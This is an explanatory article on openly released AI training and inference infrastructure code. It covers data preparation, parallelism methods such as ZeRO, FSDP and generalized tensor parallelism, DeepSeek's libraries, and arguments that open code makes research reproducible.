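# Open release of AI training and inference infrastructure code

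## What infrastructure code is and what labs publish of it

Infrastructure code is the software that prepares data for an AI model, trains the model across many chips, and runs the finished model for its users. It is separate from the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output. A company can publish the weights, the code, both or neither.

AI laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies all give away some of this software and build on what others have released. The Chinese lab DeepSeek acknowledged in April 2025 that its training framework relies on PyTorch, a free machine-learning library that began at Meta, and that it had built its serving software on vLLM, an open project. Most of what follows concerns large language models, where efficient software is worth a great deal of money because compute (the amount of calculation a job takes, or the chips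 available to do it) is expensive.

### From raw text to a trained model

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. It is a convenient example to follow through the whole process because Ai2 published the software for almost every step. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the programs by name.

The work begins with web pages, program code and scientific PDFs. The tool olmOCR turns the PDFs into plain text, and duplodocus removes duplicates, which waste compute and make the model more likely to memorise text. A third tool, datamap-rs, does the general processing, and a set of recipes called dolma3 sets how much of each source to include. The output is a stream of tokens, which are fragments of text, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Ai2's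 cleaned pool held 9 trillion tokens, and its main training mix about 6 trillion.

A training framework, which at Ai2 is OLMo-core, then feeds those tokens to the model. At each step the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text. The framework compares the predictions with the real text, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves all of them slightly. For the version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights, Ettinger and colleagues repeated this over 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about nine and a half days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024.

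Training requires so many chips for memory as well as speed. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) calculates the memory needed for a larger model, Marin 535B-A23B, which the Marin project built in public. During training, each weight (or "parameter") takes up 16 bytes: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient (the direction and size of the correction), four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for running averages kept by the optimiser (the rule for updating weights). For 535 billion parameters, that comes to almost 8 tebibytes. One Nvidia B200 chip holds 185 gibibytes, so this data would fill more than 43 chips, and intermediate results need further memory. The framework therefore has to divide the model, its data or its state among the chips and keep them synchronised. Engineers call each way of dividing the work a form of parallelism.

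Marin 535B-A23B is also a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each expert layer has 384 experts, and a small component called the router picks eight of them for each token. Two more experts process every token. As a result, only about 23 billion of the model's 535 billion parameters are used for each token. This design lets a model store more without a proportional rise in calculation. According to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), nearly all the leading Chinese labs had moved to it by January 2026.

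This design creates traffic between chips, because a token on one chip may need an expert on another, and the result has to come back. In Marin's hardware, each chip can send up to 900 gigabytes a second within a rack, but only 50 between racks. A communication library moves the data over these links. DeepSeek (2025) described DeepEP as the first open-source library for this exchange between experts. DeepEP has one set of routines tuned for volume, which suits training, and another tuned for short delays, which suits answering users.

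The calculation on each chip runs in kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, most commonly multiplying two matrices. DeepSeek's DeepGEMM does this with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process, and its core is only about 300 lines long. Such code matters because a chip rarely gets near its advertised speed. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful model computation, and doubling it halves the time a training run takes. Wojdyla reports 21.5% for Marin's large run. Google's engineers reached as high as 57.4% when they trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on Google's own chips, but that model is far smaller and has no experts to send tokens to, so the two figures don't show which software is more efficient.

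Utilisation can even affect a model's architecture. Marin had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips from mid-July 2026 and a December deadline. Dial (2026) recalls in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team asked every week whether another week of tuning utilisation would give a better model by December than starting the training run immediately. The utilisation they could achieve influenced the architecture more than how efficiently a design learned or how fast it would later run. The model finished its main training, on 18 trillion tokens, on 5 November.

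Runs of this length crash, so the framework regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume. The durations for Olmo 3 include time lost to crashes and restarts. Checkpoints of a very large model can take up terabytes, and the storage system has to save them while also supplying training data. DeepSeek wrote and published its own file system, 3FS, for training and inference. Researchers also use checkpoints to study what a model could do at each point in its training.

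This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. A post-training framework, such as Ai2's Open Instruct, then trains it further. Open Instruct first trains the model on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and the framework adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage is awkward to engineer because the software must run the model and train it in the same loop. Ettinger and colleagues made their reinforcement learning four times faster by changing both algorithms and infrastructure. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter "Think" model. They estimate that those 56 days cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour,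 excluding earlier research.

Feuer (2026), who works on Marin, argues in *Post-Training in the Open* that open software is weaker for reinforcement learning than for the earlier steps, and that the open frameworks are immature compared with those of the frontier labs. Marin started from two open frameworks, SkyRL and Harbor, but still had to develop its own stack.

### From a trained model to an answer

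Running a trained model is called inference, and the software that does it for many users at once is an inference engine. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open engines. A conversion step first turns each prompt into tokens in the exact format used in training. The engine then processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, in a phase called prefill. In the next phase, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

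The engine stores intermediate results for every token so far (the "keys" and "values" of the model's attention mechanism) in the KV cache. This saves it from reprocessing the entire text for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and takes up memory that the weights also need. An engine can also keep it between requests that begin with the same text. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests in a two-hour sample of DeepSeek's traffic averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and that most of those tokens benefited from caching. At that length, a service that recomputed everything would use most of its chips to reprocess text.

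The conversion step can determine whether two copies of a model behave alike. DeepSeek published its code for this step, deepseek-recipe, in October 2026. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026), its logic matches DeepSeek's official service so that other companies hosting the model get the same behaviour.

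### Degrees of publication

Releases described as "open-source infrastructure" differ mainly in how much they include, from a blog post to a complete record of a training run. The licence seldom prevents reuse, because most of this code carries either the MIT licence or Apache 2.0, both of which let anyone use, change and sell it. Apache 2.0 also explicitly grants patent rights.

At the low end, a lab publishes only a description. DeepSeek has not released the code that manages its KV cache or the code that balances load between machines, because both are closely tied to its internal systems. Riley (2026) reports in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that the company instead explained how they work in a post on the Chinese site Zhihu. No software licence applies, since no code is released. A competent engineering team can learn a lot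 from such a post, but it has to write and debug the code itself.

A separate library handles one part of a training or inference system and is released without the rest. Examples include DeepSeek's DeepEP, DeepGEMM and 3FS, all under the MIT licence. The first two came out in February 2025, in a week when the company released one repository a day. Two months later, DeepSeek explained that it had not released its full inference engine because the code had drifted far from the version of vLLM it started from, it depended on in-house tools for managing clusters, and a small research team could not maintain a large public project. These reasons are credible, and they show that code can stay private because of ordinary engineering difficulties, without anyone deciding to keep it secret.

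Labs also publish cut-down reference versions, which show how a model works but are not what the publisher runs. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a plain PyTorch version that it labels inefficient and provides so that readers can check the architecture. Feuer observes that some newer labs build private reinforcement-learning frameworks for training and sometimes release weaker versions. He names no lab, and Marin is in some sense a rival to all of them, so his remark is better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is.

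Production code is the software that handles the publisher's own traffic. The current example is DeepInfer, DeepSeek's inference engine, which the company released under Apache 2.0 on 20 October 2026. Another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, had already published its serving system, Mooncake. Production code can be hard to distinguish from a cut-down version, though. DeepInfer is production code, but it lacks the cache-management and load-balancing parts, and it supported only one model at release.

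The fullest form of release is code together with its configurations and data. A configuration is the file of settings for a particular run: the size of the model, how fast the weights change, how the work is divided among chips. Without it, outsiders have the training framework but not the procedure for the run. Ai2 published all of this for Olmo 3, along with logs and intermediate checkpoints, and VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* gives the licence as Apache 2.0. The chip maker AMD did much the same in September 2026 for a small mixture-of-experts model trained on its own chips. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists training code, settings, data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage. The newest case is a suite of five small models from 30 November 2026, for which Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* counts 1,707 intermediate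 checkpoints. Marin goes further in one respect, because its team publishes a forecast of the result before the run and streams the measurements live.

### Code without weights, weights without code

Most so-called open-source models consist of weights alone, with the data and the training process kept private, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. For the gpt-oss models, for example, OpenAI published the weights and enough code to run them, but not the code that trained them.

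DeepSeek is a more mixed case. It has released the weights of its R1 model under a free license and published excellent libraries for parts of a training system. But the European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on openness, rated the DeepSeek family "at best 'open weights'" in 2025, because important parts of the training process and all the training data remained closed. (A contributor reported this in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI.)

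Outsiders can write some of the code that labs do not publish. When DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 model in April 2026, two open projects supported it the same day, SGLang for inference and Miles for reinforcement learning, according to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026). A lab can therefore publish weights with little code of its own and still have them widely used within hours. But outsiders cannot reconstruct the original training run this way, because the weights do not reveal the data or settings that produced them.

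Labs also publish infrastructure code without publishing model weights. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models private, though it publishes those of the smaller Gemma family, and it maintains MaxText, a public framework for training large models. To show what MaxText could do, Google's engineers retrained Ai2's smaller Olmo 3 model from scratch on the chips that Google rents out through its cloud business (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*). Ai2 has also published code before weights. Its Olmo-core 3, which Wiggers (2026) presented on 1 October in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, can train mixture-of-experts models in the trillion-parameter range, and it came out before the generation of Olmo models it was built for.

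### What the code is for

Google's retraining of Olmo 3 illustrates how hard it is to say what all this publication achieves. It was a replication, which scientists ask for and rarely get. It also advertised Google's cloud and showed anyone with access to enough chips a working recipe for training a modern model.

One view is that published code mainly serves reproducibility. Ettinger and colleagues argue that research needs the whole path to a model to be open, not just the finished model. If they are right, outsiders should be able to use the code to reproduce published results, and releases without data or settings should be worth much less to science than releases with them.

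A second view is that released code mainly helps more people train models. Wiggers presents this as a benefit because the cost of compute now keeps many academics and smaller labs out of advanced work. It is a drawback for a government that restricts chip exports to hold back a rival, because more efficient software lets the rival do more with the chips it has. Evidence that the code has this effect would be models that someone trained with it and could not otherwise have afforded to train, especially any that come close to the frontier.

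The third answer is that firms release what increases demand for their chips, cloud services or models, and keep what gives them an edge. If so, benefits to science and wider access would be side effects, and how a firm makes its money would best predict what it publishes next.

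## How released training code works

The usefulness of published training code to an outsider depends on what the code does and which parts are hard to write. The code that prepares the text is the easiest to follow. Most of the engineering goes into dividing a model among chips and keeping those chips busy while data moves between them.

### Preparing the text

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took 104 of its periodic releases, with nothing later than December 2024, and used simple rules to cut 252.6 billion documents to a workable number.

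An archived page contains menus and formatting code as well as its main text, so a pipeline first extracts the main text. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, but according to *MoganBert-TR* (2026), it still contains menus and other residue. The developers of that Turkish language model therefore extracted the main text from the raw pages with Trafilatura, an open tool. Their software then checks the language of each page, applies rules of thumb about quality, masks personal information and grades the text with a trained classifier.

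Next, the software removes duplicates. To find exact copies, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. Near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different footers, require a method called MinHash. Each document is split into overlapping runs of five words, and the similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. Computing this for every pair among billions of documents is infeasible, so MinHash uses a function to give each run a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity.

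One such number is too noisy, so the Turkish pipeline uses 112 functions in 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as likely duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. For documents of similarity s, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, or 92% when s is 0.8 but only 5% when s is 0.5. The method catches most near-copies but few texts that are merely related. Ettinger and colleagues ran MinHash on 32 portions of the data, then checked the results by directly comparing every pair of documents within each cluster it found. Duplodocus can spread this job over many machines.

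Other developers assemble similar pipelines from released parts. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes one that extracts text with Trafilatura and filters it with the open Datatrove framework and some custom modules. Its developers wrote their own distributed deduplication code and fine-tuned models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen series to grade the remaining documents.

The last step turns text into tokens and stores them so that the training framework can read them quickly. *Modalities, a PyTorch-native Framework For Large-scale LLM Training and Research* (Lübbering, Ruland and colleagues, 2026) describes software that first records where each document begins and ends. One process then reads the documents in order, several others convert them to tokens in parallel, and another writes the result to an indexed file, so the trainer can jump to any document. The software also shuffles the documents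 and cuts them into chunks for training. On a single server, it processed 31 million tokens a second, seven times as many as Nvidia's Megatron-LM. At that rate, one machine would convert Olmo 3's 6-trillion-token mix in a little over two days, so tokenisation is not a bottleneck for a small lab.

DeepSeek's engine for this stage, *smallpond* (2025), divides a very large table among machines and runs DuckDB, an open-source database program, on each part. Users can regroup the rows so that all rows with the same key are in the same part, the basic operation for removing duplicates. In a standard sorting test, 50 computing machines and 25 storage machines sorted 110.5 tebibytes in just over 30 minutes.

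Smallpond stores its data on 3FS, the Fire-Flyer File System, which combines the solid-state drives of many servers and presents them as one set of ordinary files. It keeps several copies of the data and guarantees that a program always reads the latest version, which prevents a common source of programming errors. DeepSeek's cluster of 180 storage servers delivered 6.6 tebibytes a second while training jobs were also using it. That is roughly four-fifths of the theoretical maximum of about 8.2, given each server's two 200-gigabit network links. Many systems shuffle their data before training because reading from storage in random order is slow, but 3FS is fast enough to let each machine fetch samples in random order during the run.

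Smallpond is mainly useful to someone who already has a cluster and a plan for the data. It doesn't include rules for choosing which text to keep, and DeepSeek hasn't published the rules it uses. Ai2's list of filters and deduplication settings is more useful for reproducing a model.

### Why one chip is not enough

Training state (the weights and everything stored to update them) usually takes 16 bytes per parameter, as it does in Marin, so even a small model can be too big to train on one chip. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper from Microsoft, gives the example of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights fill only 3 gigabytes, but it could not be trained on a chip with 32 gigabytes of memory, because the full state takes 24 and the activations (the intermediate results for each token) need additional memory. A model with a trillion parameters has 16 terabytes of state, which alone would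 fill 54 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are among its newest and hold about 298 gigabytes each.

The 16-byte figure is a convention, and engineers can reduce it somewhat. DeepSeek halved the largest item by storing the optimiser's averages for its V3 model as 16-bit numbers. Even with such savings, a trillion-parameter model does not fit on one chip.

Once the state is spread over many chips, they have to exchange pieces of it, and three standard operations cover most of the traffic. In an all-gather, each chip starts with one piece of a matrix and ends with the whole matrix. In a reduce-scatter, each chip starts with its own version of the whole matrix and ends with one piece of the sum of all versions. An all-reduce leaves every chip with the entire sum. According to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), with N chips and a matrix of T bytes, each chip transfers T ×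 (N − 1)/N bytes in an all-gather or a reduce-scatter, and twice that in an all-reduce. With many chips, these amounts are close to T and 2T bytes.

### Ways of dividing the work

**Data parallelism** gives every chip a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The chips add up their gradients with one all-reduce per training step, so the copies stay identical. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, each chip transfers almost 28 gigabytes per step. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, Nvidia, 2026) notes that the chips can transfer this data while they are still calculating other gradients. Data parallelism saves time but no memory, since each chip still holds all 16 bytes per parameter.

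**Sharded data parallelism** removes that duplication. Each chip still processes its own part of the batch but permanently stores only a fraction of the training state. ZeRO does this in three stages, and *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) gives the arithmetic. The last column below shows the largest model that fits on 64 chips of 32 gigabytes each, ignoring activations.

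| Stage | What the chips divide | Bytes per parameter on each of N chips | With 64 chips | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 16 | 16 | 2 billion |
| ZeRO-1 | Optimiser state, including the precise weights | 4 + 12/N | 4.19 | 7.6 billion |
| ZeRO-2 | Gradients as well | 2 + 14/N | 2.22 | 14.4 billion |
| ZeRO-3 | The 16-bit weights as well | 16/N | 0.25 | 128 billion |

PyTorch's version of the last stage is called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Just before a chip needs a layer, it collects the missing weights from the other chips with an all-gather, then deletes them after use. It does this once in the forward pass, which produces the predictions, and again in the backward pass, which produces the gradients. A reduce-scatter then distributes the gradients. The total traffic is 1.5 times that of plain data parallelism if each chip processes its share of the batch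 all at once. If a chip splits that share into microbatches, it normally has to collect the weights again for each one.

Transfers also become inefficient when very large groups of chips share a model. Lübbering and colleagues calculate that when 1,024 chips share an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each chip's piece of a block (a group of layers) is only about 0.4 megabytes. Starting each transfer then takes longer than the transfer itself. Their framework can collect larger units at a time, but this uses some extra memory.

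**Tensor parallelism** splits the calculation inside each layer. A typical block multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple function f to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B. Tensor parallelism splits A into a left half A₁ and a right half A₂, and B into a top half B₁ and a bottom half B₂, so each chip needs only half of each matrix. One chip computes f(XA₁)B₁, the other computes f(XA₂)B₂, and the sum of their results is exactly f(XA)B.

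That final sum requires an all-reduce of activations in every such block for every microbatch. The chips cannot start it until they have results to add, so it is hard to overlap with other work, and engineers normally use tensor parallelism only between chips with very fast links. Splitting matrices too finely also leaves each chip with small multiplications, which it performs less efficiently.

A refinement called sequence parallelism also divides the activations that lie between these blocks, replacing each all-reduce with a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as saving memory without adding traffic. Fan and colleagues count 25% more traffic, because the backward pass has to gather the inputs a second time.

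**Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage passes its activations to the next one and later receives gradients back. This requires little communication, and each chip stores only its own stage's weights. The drawback is idle time, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first microbatch reaches it, and the first stage runs out of new microbatches before the last stage finishes.

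Let p be the number of stages and m the number of microbatches in a training step, and suppose every stage takes one unit of time for the forward and backward pass of one microbatch. Each stage then works for m units and is idle for p − 1, so the idle share is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1). With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, that is 7/39, or 18%. (Some engineers divide the idle time by the working time instead, which gives 22%.) *GLM-130B* (2022) reports an idle share of 3.8% for a Chinese-English model trained with 8 stages and 176 microbatches. Raising m lowers the idle share, but it requires a larger batch or smaller microbatches, and chips process very small microbatches inefficiently.

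Better schedules reduce the waste. In the simplest one, all forward passes come before all backward passes, so each stage has to keep the activations of all m microbatches. The "1F1B" schedule alternates forward and backward passes, so each stage keeps only those of about p microbatches. An interleaved schedule gives each chip several smaller, non-adjacent stages. With two per chip, the idle share in the example falls from 18% to 10%, but the chips pass activations more often. "Zero-bubble" schedules split each backward pass into two parts. They first compute the gradients that the preceding stage needs, then use time that would otherwise be idle to compute the gradients for the stage's own weights.

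*Breaking the Bubble* (2026) proposes letting pipeline stages continue without waiting for one another at the end of a step. The forward and backward passes of a microbatch may then use slightly different versions of the weights. With eight stages and four microbatches, the versions would differ by at most two updates. An ordinary pipeline of that size would be idle 64% of the time.

**Context parallelism** splits a long text across chips so that each chip holds fewer activations. Most layers process each token separately, so they need no extra traffic between chips. Attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, needs the keys and values of tokens on other chips. When Nvidia's engineers went from 8,000-token to million-token texts on 512 chips, training throughput per chip fell by 30%. Attention grew from 3% to 64% of the chips' activity, and almost none of the context-parallel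 traffic overlapped with calculation.

**Expert parallelism** splits a mixture-of-experts model by placing whole experts on different chips. One all-to-all exchange dispatches each token to the chips that hold its selected experts, and a second returns the results to be combined. This saves much memory per chip because experts make up most of the model. Each token goes to at most as many chips as it has selected experts, so traffic per chip levels off as the group grows. The load can be uneven, because when many tokens are routed to the same expert, its chip takes longer and the others sit idle until it finishes.

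Real training runs combine several of these methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a 671-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips with a 16-stage pipeline, 64-way expert parallelism and ZeRO-1. The engineers saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid tensor parallelism, whose overhead they considered high.

Most of these ideas date from about 2018 and 2019, and they spread as public code. *GPipe* (2018) presented Google's open-source pipeline library, in which users had to specify only a list of layers, the number of partitions and the number of microbatches. Nvidia's Megatron-LM followed in 2019 with tensor parallelism for language models, and Microsoft published ZeRO that autumn. Nvidia still releases new training methods under the Megatron-LM name.

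### Five methods as one

Choosing among the many parallelism methods is a difficult engineering problem. The November 2026 paper by Fan and colleagues simplifies it by showing that data, tensor, sequence, context and sharded data parallelism are all versions of one scheme when applied to the matrix multiplications that hold most of a model's parameters. They call this scheme generalized tensor parallelism (GTP).

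Each of these multiplications takes a matrix of activations, with one row per token, and a matrix of weights. An engineer can spread the layer over t × c chips by cutting the weights into t parts and the tokens into c parts. Each part of the weights is then duplicated on c chips, and each part of the activations on t chips. To avoid this duplication, each chip can store a smaller piece of either input and rebuild what it needs with an all-gather just before the multiplication.

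These choices produce the familiar methods. If t is 1 and the chips rebuild nothing, the result is data parallelism when each chip has whole texts, and context parallelism when each has a section of a text. If c is 1, the result is tensor parallelism, or sequence parallelism if the chips also rebuild the activations. If t is 1 and all the chips share one set of weights that they rebuild when needed, the result is FSDP. Engineers can add pipeline and expert parallelism as separate methods.

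The weight-sharing group can also be smaller than the whole set of chips. If r chips share each part of the weights, the number of chips that together hold one copy of a weight matrix is

p = t × r

The software cuts a matrix into t parts and divides each part among a group of r chips. With t = 2 and r = 2, each chip stores a quarter of the matrix and collects one other quarter before it multiplies. The chips in a group exchange weights frequently, so they can be connected by fast links. Slower links carry only the gradients that separate groups exchange once per step.

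Raising t reduces weight traffic but increases activation traffic. If transfer speed is the only concern, the scheme's formula for the best t is √(1.2 × (h′/s) × b), where h′ is the inner width of the layer, s is the number of tokens per chip, and b is the speed of the links that carry activations divided by the speed of those that carry weights. Nvidia tested GTP on an internal mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, 130 billion of them active for each token. For the model's inner width of 10,240, with 8,192 tokens per chip and equally fast links, the formula gives about 1.2. Nvidia used t = 1, which means it divided the weights entirely by sharing and rebuilding them.

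Much of GTP's speed comes from when it requests weights. A chip has to calculate activations before it can send them, but it can request weights well in advance. Existing FSDP software usually requests weights a block at a time, so the first multiplication in a block waits for weights that only later ones need. GTP schedules requests separately for each multiplication. It requests most weights one multiplication ahead, and expert weights, which may have to come from another rack, a full block ahead. Requesting everything earlier would fill the memory. When Fan and colleagues switched off their three scheduling rules, throughput fell by 19.8% on a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 5.9% on a shortened version of the internal model.

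The full internal model trained at 13.0 exaFLOP/s, or 13 billion billion operations a second, on 12,288 GB300 chips. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, such a cluster would process 10 trillion tokens in about a week. Each chip kept 98% of its speed when the cluster grew from 4,096 to 12,288 chips and the batch grew in proportion, which is the easier case. Each kept 92% when the cluster doubled from 6,144 chips and the batch stayed the same, which is the relevant test for a developer who wants to finish a fixed training run sooner.

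Fan and colleagues also compared GTP with other software on up to 1,024 chips. GTP was 1.05 to 1.55 times as fast as Nvidia's own FSDP implementation across three models, and 1.04 times as fast as PyTorch's in one matched test. It was 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast as a tuned recipe with a pipeline on a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 30 of its 61 layers.

That last advantage depends on the conditions. GTP used 29–48% more memory than the pipeline, because each method ran with the microbatch size that suited it best. On 256 chips with one text per microbatch, GTP was slower, at 601 trillion operations a second per chip against the pipeline's 743. With two texts, GTP reached 944 because each chip had enough calculation to do while weights were being transferred, and the pipeline fell to 698. Larger batches cut GTP's lead from 26% to 16%.

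The pipeline was also unbalanced. It had four stages, each split into four parts, and 16 microbatches. For that setup, the formula gives an ideal idle share of 3/67, or 4.5%. But chips in the first stage spent 29% of each step on transfers and waiting, mainly because the last stage had 20% more calculation than average. A team with better-balanced stages would gain less from switching. Fan and colleagues recommend adding a pipeline when the batch is large and the stages are even, or when the weight traffic can't overlap with calculation.

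GTP also suits Nvidia's newest hardware particularly well. The tests used racks in which fast links join 72 chips, so a group of 64 chips could exchange weights entirely over those links. DeepSeek trained V3 on machines with eight chips each, where the same group would have spanned eight machines and relied on much slower links between them.

Fan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with and without GTP to check that the method does not harm learning. The two versions' error on held-out text differed by 0.16% on average. The code is public in Megatron-LM, but the 2-trillion-parameter model remains internal, so outsiders can adopt the method but cannot repeat that model's training run.

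### DeepSeek's libraries

DeepSeek faced a harder communication problem with V3 because it used Nvidia's H800, a chip for the Chinese market with reduced link speeds. Chips in the same machine could exchange 160 gigabytes a second, but chips in different machines could exchange only 50. With experts spread over eight machines, moving tokens took about as long as calculating with them, so a straightforward program would have left the chips idle about half the time. DeepSeek released its main remedies as separate libraries in February 2025.

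**DualPipe** is a pipeline schedule that pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another, so that a chip can calculate for one while the other's tokens are travelling. It cuts both passes into short pieces: attention, dispatch to the experts, the experts' calculation, and the return of the results. DualPipe gets these pairs by feeding microbatches into the pipeline from both ends. Each chip therefore needs weights for two different stages, which doubles the memory for parameters. DeepSeek could accept this because expert parallelism had already made each chip's share of the parameters small.

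DualPipe's main advantage is that it overlaps communication with computation. The V3 report states that it also has much less idle time than earlier schedules, but the report's formulas support this clearly for 1F1B and only weakly for the zero-bubble schedule. Suppose a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, half of the backward pass is spent computing weight gradients, and communication takes no time. With 16 pipeline stages, the idle time is then equal to 45 forward passes for 1F1B, 15 for the zero-bubble schedule and 14 for DualPipe.

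The public DualPipe code is less complete than its description suggests. The library supplies the schedule, but Li, Deng and Liang tell users in *DualPipe* that real applications need a custom routine to overlap the forward and backward passes for their particular model. Users therefore have to interleave computation and data transfers themselves, which is difficult to do well.

Publication allowed outsiders to improve the design. *DualPipe could be better without the Dual*, a post from Sea AI Lab, points out that the two halves of the schedule mirror each other. One can cut the schedule in half, keep a single copy of each stage, and spread a larger number of shorter stages over the same chips, which halves the memory needed for parameters.

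**DeepEP** moves tokens between experts. V3's router picks eight experts for each token, and if these were on eight different machines, the token would cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines. DeepEP sends the token once to each machine, to the chip in the same position as the sending chip. That chip forwards it over the fast internal links to all the chosen experts in the machine. Because the internal links are 3.2 times as fast, the forwarding can happen during the slower transfers. DeepSeek calculated that a token could use up to 13 experts with the same communication overhead.

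Moving data also occupies part of the chip. V3's training reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processing units for communication rather than calculation. The second version of *DeepEP* reduces the number of units reserved in this kind of training from 24 to between four and six, and supports groups of up to 2,048 chips. Its documentation reports transfers of 90 gigabytes a second between two machines, but that figure includes data that never leaves a machine. Engineers at Tencent and Ant Group have contributed faster variants, and another contributed branch runs on AMD chips.

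DeepSeek released a companion tool, EPLB, to even out the load among experts.

**DeepGEMM** performs the matrix multiplications using 8-bit numbers. In theory, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range of values. Software normally scales a whole matrix by one factor so that its largest value just fits, which means a single unusually large value pushes all the others towards zero. DeepSeek uses a separate factor for each group of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of weights, so an outlier affects only its own group or block.

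The second problem is the H800 chip's limited precision. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and DeepSeek found that the chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision in these running sums when it works with 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. To limit this error, DeepSeek moves the partial sum to a 32-bit register after every 128 products. It also keeps sensitive components, including attention and the router, at higher precision throughout. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

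*DeepGEMM* makes this method available to others and handles experts that receive different numbers of tokens. At its release, DeepSeek reported a top speed of more than 1,350 trillion operations a second, and by April 2025 an update had raised that to 1,550 trillion on an H800. A larger change came in April 2026 with Mega MoE, a kernel that sends tokens to the experts, performs both of the experts' multiplications and returns the results in one program. It overlaps calculation and transfers within that program, whereas DualPipe overlaps them across separate programs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) devotes a section to this finer kind of overlap.

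DeepGEMM runs only on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which require scaling factors in different formats. A lab with other hardware can reuse the numerical method but has to rewrite the kernels.

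## The case that released code makes AI research reproducible

DeepSeek's libraries are tools for building a model, but people who argue that released code makes research reproducible value it more as a record of how a model was built. Most of them build models themselves and publish the whole process: Ai2, the Marin project, the Swiss team behind the Apertus models, Hugging Face with its small SmolLM models, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that released the Pythia suite in 2023. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), one of Olmo 3's developers, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the weights, the training data and the code, "for replication, modification or study".

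*The World Is Something We Make* (Recht, 2026) credits much of machine learning's progress to a habit of sharing tasks, code and benchmarks, which the statistician David Donoho calls "frictionless reproducibility". Recht traces the habit to work on digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s. In Recht's account, the companies that built large language models broke with it by refusing to name their training data, and then closed off the rest of their research. Closed laboratories have since built the strongest models, so progress can clearly continue without openness. Recht's argument about auditing is stronger. Outsiders can only check a process they can see, and weights alone are like a compiled program, which runs but reveals little about how it was made.

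### Choices that papers omit

A training result depends on many settings, and a paper has room for only some of them. Dial lists dozens for Marin 535B-A23B. The random starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 divided by the square root of the model's width. One step inside attention uses a fixed multiplier of 1.3. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, rises during the first 1% of the run and then falls in a straight line to 5% of its peak. The team also changed several things partway through, including the data mix, the software that moves tokens between experts, and the length of the training texts, which grew from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Someone who knew only the model's size and the number of training tokens would train a different model.

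Code and configuration files record most of these choices, because the program needs them to run. Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model changed hardware and architecture during training. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the project's software logged the settings, code versions, datasets and measurements throughout, so others can still retrace the run. Feuer writes that everything needed to reproduce Marin's 67-billion-parameter model is public, but it is spread across GitHub and the chat service Discord, so a reader may have to search old conversations for the reason behind a setting.

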